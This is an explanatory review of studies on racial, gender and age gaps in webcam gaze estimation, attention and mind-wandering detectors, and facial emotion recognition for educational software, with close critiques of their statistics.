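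Even the lowest of these average errors is large for predicting a learner's state. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, an error of 10 to 12 degrees shifts the estimated gaze point by between 10 and 13 cm, at least a third of the width of a laptop screen. Without calibration, models like these could not identify which paragraph a student is reading, though they might detect that she has turned towards the window.

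Gender gaps were smaller. On Gaze360, every model was 0.2 to 0.8 degrees less accurate for men. On GazeCapture, the gap was under 0.6 degrees for every model except MCGaze, and its direction varied.

Two groups can have similar average errors even when their errors are distributed differently. Akgül and colleagues measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one group's errors would have to shift, on average, to match the spread of the other's. For GazeTR on GazeCapture, the Caucasian and Afro-American averages differ by only 0.4 degrees, but the distance is 2.6. The two groups must therefore have quite different mixtures of small and large errors.

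#### Frames are not people

Nearly all the ethnic differences are statistically significant in the paper's tests, but those tests treat every frame as an independent observation. Frames of one person show the same eyes and glasses, often in the same light, so a thousand of them contain much less information than one frame from each of a thousand people.

A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per person and r is the correlation between errors in frames of the same person. As a made-up example, suppose there are 10,000 frames, 100 from each person, and r is 0.3. The divisor is then 30.7, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 326 independent ones, and the test statistic falls by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of the divisor. With these values, PureGaze's statistic for Caucasian and Afro-American faces on Gaze360 would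 drop from 5.6 to about 1, below the usual cut-off of about 2.

All five models showed the gap on Gaze360, which is some evidence that it is real. This is weaker evidence than five separate studies would give, because the team trained and tested every model on the same people. If several of the Afro-American people in the test images happened to be in shade, all five models could do worse on them for that reason.

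#### Three attempts to close the gap

Akgül and colleagues then retrained the models in three ways that gave the smaller groups more influence. Oversampling duplicates frames from the smaller groups until all groups are equal in size. Resampling draws frames from these groups more often during training. Loss reweighting counts errors on these groups more heavily.

No method reduced the bias reliably. With oversampling, PureGaze's error gap between Caucasian and Afro-American faces on Gaze360 fell from 1.5 to 1.1 degrees, but CrossGaze's grew from 0.8 to 1.5. Resampling reduced PureGaze's gap further, to 0.7 degrees, though about a third of that improvement came from larger errors on Caucasian faces. After loss reweighting by ethnicity, MCGaze no longer had a significant gap between Asian and Caucasian faces on Gaze360, but its errors for both groups rose from around 11 degrees to around 18.

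The study made 160 before-and-after comparisons for each method, covering five models, two collections, four pairs of groups and four measures of difference. Oversampling improved the measure in 68 comparisons, and resampling and loss reweighting each improved it in 77. In some of the rest, the measure was already at its limit and could not visibly improve, but in others it got worse.

The researchers suggest that extra copies of a dark, low-contrast picture may only teach the model that picture's noise, and that balancing the groups does not help if one group's pictures come from darker rooms. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. If they are right, developers need clearer pictures of under-represented people in varied light, which cost more than changing the training procedure.

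### Accuracy figures from two vendors

Commercial webcam trackers usually calibrate to each person, so their errors are much smaller. The vendor RealEye published validation data from 5,375 sessions with its Webcam v3 tracker. The median error was 6.7% of the screen's diagonal overall, 5.3% for the group RealEye labels White and 9.1% for the group it labels Black. The medians for East Asian, South Asian, Latino and "Other" faces fell in between. RealEye says the tracker is accurate enough for typical studies in every group and calls the differences "real, but modest", though the largest median is 1.7 times the smallest.

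A program assigned these groups from the first webcam image of each session, so lighting could account for part of the gap, as it could in the Louisville proctoring study. The company excluded 302 sessions with no identifiable skin tone from the group figures. It also removed outliers before calculating those figures, starting with 913,699 images and ending with 708,272 valid samples. It doesn't report how many samples it removed from each group, and if it removed more from one than another, the published gap could be too small or too large.

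iMotions reports no significant difference by ethnicity (p = 0.18) in its 2023 study, in which participants stated their own ethnicity. The median error for all 255 people was 2.08 degrees, or about 2.2 cm at 60 cm, close to RealEye's overall figure on a laptop. But the company tested for group differences only among the 235 people whose error was below 5.5 degrees. If tracking fails badly more often in some groups, leaving out the 20 worst cases removes the best evidence of it. The remaining people were divided among six ethnic groups, about 39 in each on average, which is few for detecting a moderate gap when individuals vary as widely as they did here.

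The company concludes that larger datasets can compensate for variation related to ethnicity, eye colour and age. That may be enough for a market researcher who wants to know where 200 people looked on average. But a tutoring program has to respond to one student, and accurate readings from other people don't correct the errors in that student's readings.

Independent studies suggest that much webcam eye-tracking data can be missing or unusable. *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* (2023) excluded 53 of 118 participants because of uneven frame rates, failed face detection or missing files. *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers* (2023) obtained usable data from 381 of 777 people. Race and ethnicity were associated with whether people completed the task, and sex and device type were associated with whether their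 data were usable. In *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, Lau and Kasneci (2026) used RealEye with 205 people and found that operating system and session length helped predict the platform's own quality grade. A student's readings may therefore depend on her computer as well as her eyes. Lau and Kasneci's review of studies from 2011 to 2025 found no established benchmarks for data quality, which makes it hard to compare one vendor's figures with another's.

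### When the error changes the answer

On a 14-inch laptop (35.6 cm diagonal), RealEye's median errors would be about 1.9 cm for the White group and 3.2 cm for the Black group. Whether that difference matters depends on what the software is used to measure. The following calculations assume that the error always equals the group's median. For the panel and the screen, they also assume that the error is equally likely to be in any direction and that the student looks at every part of the area equally often.

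| Question | Error of 1.9 cm | Error of 3.2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Which line is she reading, if lines are 0.8 cm apart and the error is straight up or down? | About 2 lines off | 4 lines off |
| How often does her gaze appear to leave a panel of 10 by 8 cm that she is looking at? | 26% of readings | 42% of readings |
| How often does it appear to leave the screen? | 11% of readings | 18% of readings |

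The tracker is too inaccurate to identify which line of text a student in either group is reading. The gap between the groups matters more when software tries to identify which panel of the screen a student is looking at. If a student is reading 2.5 cm from the right-hand edge of a slide, with a chat window next to it, an error of 1.9 cm to the right leaves her estimated gaze on the slide, but an error of 3.2 cm puts it in the chat. A program that counts time in the chat as distraction would record two equally attentive students with these errors differently. Near the edge of the screen, the 3.2 cm error would make a student appear to have looked away.

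The layout can reduce the problem. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, explain that the exact boundaries of a region matter less when a display has only a few objects, set well apart. On a crowded screen, enlarging each region does not always help, because a larger region also catches stray readings from its neighbours. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022) simulated gaze on a face in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest* and found that region size and tracker accuracy together determined how many readings ended up in the wrong place, and that they affected false hits and misses differently.

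Niehorster and colleagues faced this problem in a study of eye contact among Dutch and Japanese participants. Their wearable trackers were off by 1.7 to 3.4 degrees, and they expected data quality to differ between the two sites. They recorded only whether someone looked at the other person's face, not whether they looked at the eyes or the mouth, so that a difference in tracking would be less likely to be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. Educational software could likewise use regions large enough for the students it tracks least accurately.

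## From gaze and video to a judgement of attention

Even an accurate gaze estimate shows only where a student's eyes are pointing. A mind-wandering detector has to judge from a series of these estimates, or from video, whether the student's mind is wandering. Its judgements can be less accurate for one group than for another even if it tracks everyone's eyes equally well.

### From readings to a score

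*Webcam-Based Eye Tracking to Detect Mind Wandering and Comprehension Errors*, by Hutt, Wong and colleagues, presents a detector simple enough to follow step by step. It uses WebGazer, a free browser program that estimates gaze from an ordinary webcam. In an earlier laboratory test, WebGazer's estimates were off by about 4.2 degrees, or 4.4 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm.

For each page, the detector reduces the gaze points to ten numbers, called features. Three describe the general pattern: how many gaze points WebGazer recorded, how many different places on the screen they covered, and how widely they were spread. The spread is the root mean square distance of the points from their average position. For example, four points at the corners of a 6 by 8 cm rectangle are each 5 cm from its centre, so their spread is 5 cm. The other seven count the points on particular parts of the page,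 such as the text or one of the possible answers.

A classifier then turns the features into a score. XGBoost, which worked best for detecting mind wandering, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One tree might raise the score if a page has few gaze points, close together, while another might lower it if several points fall on the answers. These rules are the ones that best fit the people in the training data.

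Video detectors work with many more numbers. In *From the Lab to the Wild*, Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues (2024) started with ten-second webcam clips and cropped the face from each of 125 frames. A network trained to recognise facial expressions converted each crop into 2,048 numbers, and a second network, an LSTM, processed the frames in order and produced a value between 0 and 1. People cannot interpret the 2,048 numbers directly, but a tool that highlights influential parts of an image mainly marked the eyes and mouth.

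Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) has the model answer questions such as whether the student often glances away from the screen, fidgets in her chair or looks bored. The answers are easier to check than 2,048 numbers, but "looks bored" is already a judgement about her state of mind.

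### Why accurate tracking is not enough

As with the heads-up rate, a correct measurement can lead to a wrong judgement, because a student can move her eyes along every line of a page while thinking about something else.

Better equipment helps less than one might expect. Bodonhelyi and colleagues recorded people watching mathematics videos with a laboratory eye tracker that took 1,000 readings a second. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.675 (0.5 is guessing) on people whose data was not used in training. The highest AUCs were 0.62, 0.52 and 0.48 for three sets of gaze data recorded in people's homes, and between 0.57 and 0.60 for three sets of facial video. The tasks differed, so these figures do not cleanly compare the equipment, but none is high enough to support confident judgements about individual students.

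Higher figures in other studies may come from testing a model on the people it was trained on. On one collection of brain recordings, Bodonhelyi and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.59 for people who were not in the training data, whereas the original study had reported 0.88 with the same people in the training and test sets. Using a product on a new student is the harder case, because its model was not trained on her data.

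People also find mind wandering hard to see. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which human observers judged clips that the team later used for its detector, and the observers' F1 score was 0.41. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. The LSTM scored 0.46, and random guessing would score about 0.30. Both scores may be low because a face doesn't show enough of what someone is thinking.

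When a signal such as gaze is only weakly related to attention, the relationship can differ between groups of students. If attentive students in one group look away from the screen more than those in another, a detector trained on both groups may learn a rule that works poorly for both, or one that works well only for the larger group.

### The webcam reading study

Hutt and colleagues tested their detector on 278 people in two samples. The first was 105 students at the University of New Hampshire, about 83% of them White. The researchers recruited the other 173 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and sought out people of colour. Everyone took part wherever they chose, with no researcher present.

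Each participant read or listened to 60 three-sentence stories and chose the best of three endings, which stayed on the screen throughout. During 30 of the stories, the team asked participants whether they were thinking about the story or something else. These answers were the labels for mind wandering. The team also used the same gaze data to predict comprehension, defined as whether the participant would choose the right ending. Participants did so 88% of the time. The team always tested the detectors on people whose data it had not used for training.

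The comprehension detector worked fairly well, with a kappa of 0.57. The mind-wandering detector had a kappa of 0.15, still better than the 0.04 from reading time alone. It caught 21% of reported lapses, and 36% of its flags were correct. The study's chance baseline suggests that participants reported mind wandering at about 18% of the questions. At that rate, in 1,000 answers the detector would catch about 38 of 180 lapses and wrongly flag about 67 attentive moments.

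Participants stated their own race, and the researchers calculated kappa separately for each group:

| Group | People | Comprehension (kappa) | Mind wandering (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 125 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Latinx or Hispanic | 49 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Black | 42 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Other | 16 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Native American | 2 | 0.26 | −0.20 |

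The mind-wandering detector was weak for White participants and barely better than chance for Black participants. The comprehension detector worked almost equally well for both groups. There were only two Native American participants, too few to draw any conclusion about that group.

#### Was it the eye tracking?

Hutt and colleagues think a major tracking failure is unlikely. Both detectors used gaze data from the same webcams, so if WebGazer had often failed to find Black participants' faces or eyes, the comprehension detector should have failed for them too. Other results in the study support this view. Kappa for mind wandering was 0.15 both with and without glasses, and was slightly higher in dim rooms (0.17) than in well-lit ones (0.13). It fell below zero with the lights off, but that group had only eight people.

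This argument is good evidence against a large failure but not against a smaller one, which the researchers also say they cannot rule out. The comprehension detector had three pages of data for each prediction, while the mind-wandering detector had one. Comprehension was also easier to predict, because people tend to look at the ending they are about to choose. If WebGazer loses a third of the gaze points in every part of the screen, the ending with the most points will usually still have the most.

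The mind-wandering detector relied most on the number of gaze points on a page. That number falls when WebGazer loses track of the eyes. It also falls on slow computers, because WebGazer runs on the participant's own machine and the researchers did not correct for differences in speed. Patchy tracking or older laptops in one group could therefore make this detector less accurate while having little effect on the other detector. The study did not compare the number of gaze points by race, which would have been a useful check.

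The comprehension scores were also less equal when the team trained a detector on the Prolific sample alone, with a kappa of 0.67 for White participants and 0.51 for Black participants.

#### What else could explain the gap

The researchers raise the possibility that some labels are inaccurate, because some people may be less comfortable admitting that their mind has wandered. If a participant was daydreaming but said she was thinking about the story, the study counted a correct flag as a false alarm.

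The relation between gaze and thought may also vary among readers. Many gaze points might go with mind wandering for some and with careful reading for others. Hutt and colleagues mention their simple gaze features and their algorithm as possible causes, but did not test whether either worked differently by race.

A mind-wandering detector trained only on the Prolific sample, which had 39 Black and 37 White participants, still had a kappa of 0.02 for the Black participants and 0.18 for the White ones. So a common explanation for such gaps, that the training data included too few Black participants, fits poorly here. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the gap merely reflects a difference between university students and paid volunteers.

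Kappa depends on the base rate, so a group that reports less mind wandering can get a lower kappa even if the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same for everyone. But at the study's overall hit and false alarm rates, kappa would fall only from 0.15 to 0.13 if the base rate dropped from 18% to 10%. The base rate would have to drop to about 2% for kappa to fall to 0.05, so a difference in base rates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

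Chance is harder to rule out, because the paper gives no margin of error for the group figures. The difference between 0.17 and 0.04 would be a little over two standard errors if every answer were independent, but only about 1.2 if answers from the same person had a modest correlation of 0.1. A study with more people is needed to check whether the gap holds. Until then, there is no good evidence that this detector works for Black students, and the researchers call for more work before anyone uses its mind-wandering predictions.

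#### Participants with a neurological condition

Nineteen participants said they had at some time received treatment for a neurological problem. For comprehension, kappa was 0.51 for this group and 0.58 for everyone else. For mind wandering, it was 0.10 and 0.15. The researchers call this a slight decrease, but it may not be stable. With the detector trained only on the university students, kappa for mind wandering was higher for the 14 people who reported a condition (0.19) than for the rest (0.09). The question about treatment was also too broad for the result to apply to any particular condition.

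Later work has not used these data to settle the matter. Bodonhelyi and colleagues reanalysed data from this study but left out neurodivergent participants to make the datasets easier to compare.

### Gender gaps and base rates

Bühler and colleagues compared women and men in two sets of videos. In the first, 135 American university students read a scientific text in a laboratory and pressed a key whenever they noticed their minds wandering. In the second, 15 Korean students watched an hour-long lecture at home and answered a question about their attention every 40 seconds. The researchers trained their models on the American clips and used the Korean ones only for testing.

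They measured performance with AUC-PR, the area under a curve that plots the share of correct flags against the hit rate. Unlike the ordinary AUC, its value for random guessing is the base rate. In the American data, 32.6% of women's clips and 26.4% of men's came from moments of reported mind wandering, so guessing alone would give women a score 6 points higher. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how far each model got from guessing towards perfection:

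improvement over chance = (score − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

| Model, tested on American students | Women: AUC-PR | Men: AUC-PR | Women: over chance | Men: over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.380 | 0.326 | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Simple neural network | 0.419 | 0.355 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.458 | 0.328 | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| Two-way LSTM | 0.445 | 0.306 | 17.6% | 5.7% |

This correction removes the gap for the SVM, an older type of classifier that uses averages over the whole clip, but not for the LSTMs, which follow changes from frame to frame. The LSTMs improved on the simpler models for women but not consistently for men.

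Bühler and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples of men. Women made up 59% of the American sample and reported more mind wandering, and the LSTMs need a lot of training data because they have many more internal values to set. This explanation fits the pattern in the table. The team could have tested it by training on equal numbers of clips from women and men, but reports no such experiment. Another possibility is that mind wandering is more visible in how women's faces change over time, or that women noticed and reported it more promptly.

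The Korean results also favour women. The SVM improved on chance by 12.6% for women and 3.5% for men, although their base rates were nearly the same (18% and 16%). The sample had seven men, so one or two unusual faces could account for much of the difference.

The software also failed to find a face in 74 clips, so the researchers dropped them from their analysis. Of these clips, 31 (42%) came from moments of mind wandering, compared with 30% of all the American clips. Students may turn away or cover their faces more when their minds wander, and the detector would then miss some of the moments it is meant to catch. The paper does not give the number of dropped clips by gender.

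### A fairness penalty that failed on new students

Fragkiadakis and colleagues, whose classroom model estimates attention on a five-point scale, tried to make its errors more equal between women and men and across four age groups. Of the 57 students in their dataset, DIPSER, they used 39 for training, 9 for validation (choosing the model's settings) and 9 for the final test.

The test group had six women and three men, and only one person from the oldest age group. Software had inferred everyone's gender, age and ethnicity from their pictures. It classed about 95% of the students as white, so the researchers left race out of their analysis, and their results provide no evidence about it.

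The best model's average error was 0.283 points, only modestly better than the 0.312 from always predicting the average rating in the training data. Nearly all of the improvement came from the video. A model that used only video had an error of 0.287, while one that used only smartwatch data had an error of 0.313, slightly worse than the constant prediction.

To reduce the gaps, the researchers added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises during training:

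total loss = prediction loss + λ × (error of the worst-served group − error of the best-served group)

The team first averaged the error for each student and then for each group, so that a student with many recordings did not count for more. The number λ sets how much the gap matters. They tried several values and chose 0.7 for gender and 0.8 for age, based on results for the validation students.

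| Gap in average error, in points | Validation: no penalty | Validation: with penalty | Test: no penalty | Test: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Averaged over ten training runs, the penalty removed three-quarters of the gender gap among the validation students, but the gender and age gaps both grew among the test students. The gender gap among the test students shrank in only four of the runs. The team repeated the experiment with the students divided in ten different ways. The penalty reduced the gender gap in six of these divisions among the validation students but in three among the test students. It reduced the age gap in nine and two divisions, respectively.

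This result is unsurprising because the researchers chose λ partly for its small gaps on the validation students, so those gaps were likely to be smaller than the gaps on new students. The groups were also tiny. If the error for one of three men rises from 0.25 to 0.31, the men's average rises by 0.02, as much as the whole gender gap. With groups this small, a penalty can fit the peculiarities of a few people without making the model fairer to new students.

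A small gap can also come from a poor model. The smartwatch model had the smallest age gap of the three types compared, 0.096 points, but the average error for its worst-served age group was 0.364, higher than the 0.328 for the combined model's worst-served group. A school that looked only at the gap would choose the smartwatch model, even though it was less accurate for its worst-served group.

### Similar predictions are not equal accuracy

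Another approach is to make the software give women and men similar scores. Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, using DAiSEE, a public collection of 9,068 ten-second clips. Ten online workers had rated each clip's engagement on four levels from very low to very high. Their most common rating was "very high" for women and "high" for men.

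A model trained on these ratings rated women higher too. To discourage it from using gender, the researchers trained one branch of a network to recognise gender and another to rate engagement, and added a penalty when the two branches gave weight to the same visual features. The correlation between the distributions of ratings for men and women rose from 0.897 without the penalty to 0.999 with it.

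The correlation is a poor measure of this difference. Without the penalty, the model rated 23% of men's samples and 43% of women's as "very high", and all the rest as "high". Women received the top rating almost twice as often as men, yet the correlation was 0.897, close to the maximum of 1. Even a correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A model could place 0%, 0%, 80% and 20% of men in the four levels, from lowest to highest, and 12.5%, 12.5%, 52.5% and 22.5% of women. The correlation would be 1, but a quarter of the women and none of the men would be in the two lowest levels.

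Identical distributions would not show equal accuracy either. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are disengaged. Software that flags the 30 disengaged men and 30 of the engaged women produces the same distribution for both groups, but it is right about every man and wrong about 60 of the women.

In Thiering and colleagues' results, the penalty made the ratings for women and men more alike but less accurate against the labels. The F1 score for women at "very high" engagement fell from 0.50 to 0.37, while for men it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. Overall accuracy fell from 54.9% to 48%, slightly below the 49% that a program would get by rating everyone "high". Neither version was much use for finding students in difficulty, because the F1 scores for the two lowest levels were zero for both genders without the penalty and below 0.09 with it.

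The lower accuracy may or may not be a real loss, depending on the labels. If the workers rated women too generously, a model that disagrees with them may be closer to the truth, but if the women in the clips really were more engaged, the penalty made the model worse at recognising it. Thiering and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell which is the case, but conclude that an ideal classifier would always produce the same distribution for each group. That follows only if the groups are equally engaged, which is uncertain.

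Another of their tests gives better evidence that the model was using something associated with gender beyond the engagement that the workers saw. They drew samples with equal numbers of women and men at each labelled level of engagement, so an accurate model would not rate one gender higher overall. The original model still rated men as less engaged, and the penalty reduced the difference. But each sample contained only 168 items, and the test still depends on the workers' ratings being correct.

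## Reading emotion from faces of different race, gender and age

Programs that read emotion from faces face the same basic difficulty as mind-wandering detectors, which is that a state of mind shows only partly on the outside. Developers also trained many of these programs on photographs of adults with labels such as "happy" or "angry", whereas a tutoring program has to detect whether a 13-year-old is confused, bored or frustrated.

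### Two routes from a face to an emotion

Some programs go straight from the picture to a category. A neural network turns the cropped face into a long list of numerical features. Its last layer, the "head", multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give each emotion a score. A formula then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of one emotion = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the emotions)

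Suppose a program scores a cheerful child's face 2 for happy, 1 for neutral and 0.5 for surprise. These scores convert to shares of 63%, 23% and 14%, so the program outputs "happy". If the child opens her mouth to speak and this adds 2 to the surprise score, the shares become 33%, 12% and 55%, and the program outputs "surprise".

As in gaze estimation, the network can learn to use anything in its training pictures that correlates with a label, including who the person is. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, examined four widely used collections of labelled faces. By their counts, about 11% of the men's pictures are labelled "anger", compared with 4% of the women's, and 35% of the men's are labelled "happy", compared with 53% of the women's. A network trained on these pictures can reduce its errors by raising every man's anger score slightly.

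Other programs first score the muscle movements known as action units. In *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016) used the commercial program FACET to estimate 19 of these movements in each video frame. For each movement, they calculated the maximum, median and standard deviation (how much the readings varied) over several seconds. They then trained classifiers to turn these numbers, along with head position and body motion, into judgements such as "frustrated".

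The appearance of a face still affects the result in this design. Bosch and colleagues note that some people's eyebrows look raised even at rest. If that adds a constant 0.3 to every reading for "inner brow raised", the maximum and the median both rise by 0.3, but the standard deviation stays the same. Differences in face shape therefore affect measures of change less than measures of level.

Gender can affect the muscle readings too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) compared readings from OpenFace, the free toolkit, with experts' coding of 24,600 pictures. OpenFace detected raised upper eyelids with similar accuracy in men and women, but its accuracy for lowered brows differed enough that the researchers set a separate threshold for each gender. Lowered brows are a common sign of both anger and confusion.

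A person's age can affect both how accurately software detects facial movements and what those movements indicate. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* found that when FaceReader, a commercial program, reported a muscle movement, it was right slightly more often for younger faces than for older ones. The researchers point to age differences in skin colour and texture, and to training pictures that mostly show young people. Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which smiles and raised upper eyelids helped predict how confident middle-school students were in their own abilities, but did not help for college students.

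Dark skin in poor light reduces the contrast that both designs need, as it does in face detection. A face just bright enough to be detected may still be too dark for the software to measure a crease between the brows.

### Basketball players with matching smiles

In the best-known test of racial bias in emotion software, the researcher Lauren Rhue ran 400 official photographs of NBA basketball players from the 2016–17 season through Face++, a Chinese service, and Microsoft's Face API. She describes the test in The Conversation. The players were similar in age, gender and dress, and all faced the camera.

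On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. The Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. For example, Face++ gave Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. Yet it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's service rated both men more than 90% happy.

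The racial gap remained after matching. Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores at every level of smiling, while Microsoft's service did so mainly for ambiguous expressions, such as a partial smile.

Comparing players with matching smiles makes it hard to attribute the result to a difference in smiling, which was the most obvious objection. It does not rule out every explanation other than bias, because two men with the same smile can hold their brows differently, and the study had no independent record of which players looked or felt angry. The comparison also suggests that students with neutral or mixed expressions, which most students have most of the time, may be more exposed to this bias than students with broad grins.

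The results are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the emotion scores in its Face service, and existing customers lost access to them a year later. The Face++ results come from a similarly old version of that product.

### Recent audits on adult faces

Hosseini and colleagues also trained or adapted seven networks on all four collections together, then compared their results by age, gender and race. The gaps below are the largest for any single expression.

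| Model | Average accuracy | Hit-rate gap by age | By gender | By race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER | 62.4% | 5.6 points | 11.6 | 25.0 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 7.9 | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 5.8 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 8.3 | 11.8 | 20.5 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 8.5 | 10.9 | 19.2 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 9.4 | 15.4 | 27.3 |

Race produced the largest gap for every model. POSTER and CEPrompt, which were designed to read expressions, were the most accurate but had larger racial gaps than the three older networks, MobileNet, XceptionNet and ResNet.

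The exact sizes of these gaps are less certain. A program called DeepFace guessed everyone's age, gender and race, and the researchers acknowledge that its mistakes may be related to these traits. Also, the largest gap among seven expressions is more likely to come from an expression with few examples. Surprised faces labelled Indian, for instance, make up less than 0.05% of the pictures. If the 22,858 test pictures have the same mix, they include about a dozen such faces at most.

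The small age gaps provide almost no information about schoolchildren, because only about 0.3% of the pictures show anyone DeepFace judged to be 15 or younger. Nearly all the rest show people between 16 and 53.

People also disagree about these pictures, so an accuracy of about 60% is better than it looks. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* notes that two human annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the test pictures in AffectNet, the largest of the four collections. Such disagreement makes it hard to tell whether a gap between groups comes from the software or the labels.

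One way to avoid uncertain labels is to use only pictures on which everyone agrees. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* did so and still found a gap. FaceReader identified the expression correctly on all 89 Caucasian faces but on only 85% of 173 East Asian ones. DeepFace was correct on 87% of the Caucasian faces and 71% of the East Asian ones. Uncertain labels probably don't explain the gap, but lighting or the way people posed may explain some of it, because the two groups' pictures came from different collections.

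#### Multimodal language models

A school might now ask a general chatbot, instead of specialised software, what a student's face shows. There is little evidence on group differences in such models, and most of it is old. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes (2024)* tested OpenAI's model on choosing the mental state that matches a photograph of someone's eyes. GPT-4o outperformed people overall when the pictures were upright. It did better on White faces than on others, whereas people showed no significant difference.

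*From Bias to Balance (2024)* also found that the kinds of mistake differed between groups. On one collection of faces, GPT-4o mistook fear for surprise 2.46 times as often for Black women as for White women, and anger for disgust 2.1 times as often. Another model, PaliGemma, mistook a neutral face for a sad one 3.38 times as often for White women as for Black women. A single accuracy figure for each group would hide these differences, which matter because a tutoring program might respond differently to "sad" and "neutral".

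Developers have replaced those models several times since. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four newer models that handle text, images, sound and video. Gaps by age, gender and skin tone were generally smaller for images and video than for sound, but the tasks, such as estimating age, verifying identity and recognising activities, did not include reading emotion. No published study appears to compare how well the models of 2025 and 2026 read emotion from faces of different races, genders or ages.

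### Children's faces and adult training data

The most useful audit for schools, and one of the newest, is *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026), which tested five freely available models on pictures and videos of children. Developers had trained all five on AffectNet, and one also on a second collection. The models' documentation mentions no dedicated collection of children's faces.

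All five models were between 66% and 96% accurate on posed studio portraits. On CAFE, a more varied collection of pictures of children aged 2 to 8, accuracy fell to between 49% and 64%, so the best models came close to the 66% average of untrained adults. Videos of spontaneous expressions were much harder. In one set, a program that always answered "happy" would be right about roughly 34% of the clips, and the five models were right about 30% to 42%.

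Open mouths caused the most trouble. The models' average accuracy on CAFE was 69% for children with closed mouths and 46% for those with open mouths. Part of that gap arose because the two sets of pictures contained different mixtures of expressions, but 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In about 65% of the errors on open-mouthed faces, the model's label was "surprise", and more of the models made that mistake the further the child's jaw had dropped. In a classroom, children also open their mouths to talk, yawn and read aloud.

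The models also did 6 percentage points worse when children looked away from the camera. The software may therefore have more trouble reading a student's emotions when she looks down at her notes, even if it detects her face easily.

#### Race and skin tone

Accuracy on CAFE was 61% for White children and 60% for Black children, a negligible difference. It was 53% for South Asian children, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers treat that result as exploratory. They suggest, but did not test, that accuracy was lower because adult training collections contain too few South Asian faces. This fits the fact that Hosseini and colleagues' software labelled only 1.9% of pictures Indian.

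Hallmen and colleagues conclude that skin tone does not explain the bias they found. That conclusion is reasonable for these pictures, although they used race labels and did not measure skin tone. It is also consistent with the Louisville proctoring results, because home webcams often produce dark or unevenly lit pictures that a curated collection leaves out. A model may read Black and White children equally well in good portraits and still read dark-skinned students less accurately in a dim bedroom.

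Evidence from home video of younger children is inconclusive. In *Remote Data Collection During a Pandemic*, OpenFace's confidence scores for the facial landmarks it placed on infants and young children averaged 77% for 11 African American children and 87% for 57 White children. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but with only 11 children in one group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

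#### A cheap repair that does not travel

To find out where the models went wrong, Hallmen and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and retrained only the head on some of the CAFE children. Accuracy on other CAFE children rose to between 75% and 91%. The features evidently captured the relevant details of children's faces, but the adult-trained heads mapped them to the wrong emotions.

The researchers then retrained the heads on a mixture of adults and children, giving the children's pictures ten times the weight. Accuracy on new CAFE children rose by 21 to 27 points, and accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5. For one model, accuracy on open-mouthed children went from 49% to 85%. Pictures of only 10 to 25 children produced most of the improvement.

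However, the repair worked only for children photographed in the same way as those in the training data. When the team trained a head on three collections of children and tested it on a fourth, two models improved by about 5 points, one did not change, and two got worse. A vendor's statement that it has "trained on children" is therefore weak evidence. A school would need labelled pictures of its own students, taken with its own cameras, and even then the models would be reading expressions such as fear and disgust, which are uncommon in lessons.

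### Frustration in a school computer lab

Bosch and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training data and classroom by collecting their data in a public school in the south-eastern United States. They recorded 137 eighth- and ninth-grade students playing a physics game, with an inexpensive webcam on each monitor. Trained observers walked round the room, glanced at one student at a time for up to 20 seconds, and noted whether the student looked bored, confused, delighted, engaged or frustrated, judging from expression, speech, posture and progress in the game. The researchers used these 1,767 judgements to label the data.

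In 34% of instances, FACET could not register a face for long enough to be useful, because students moved quickly, turned away, covered their faces with their hands or sat in poor light. The researchers left these instances out of the accuracy figures and did not break them down by gender or ethnicity, so the figures could hide a difference between groups in how often FACET could register a face.

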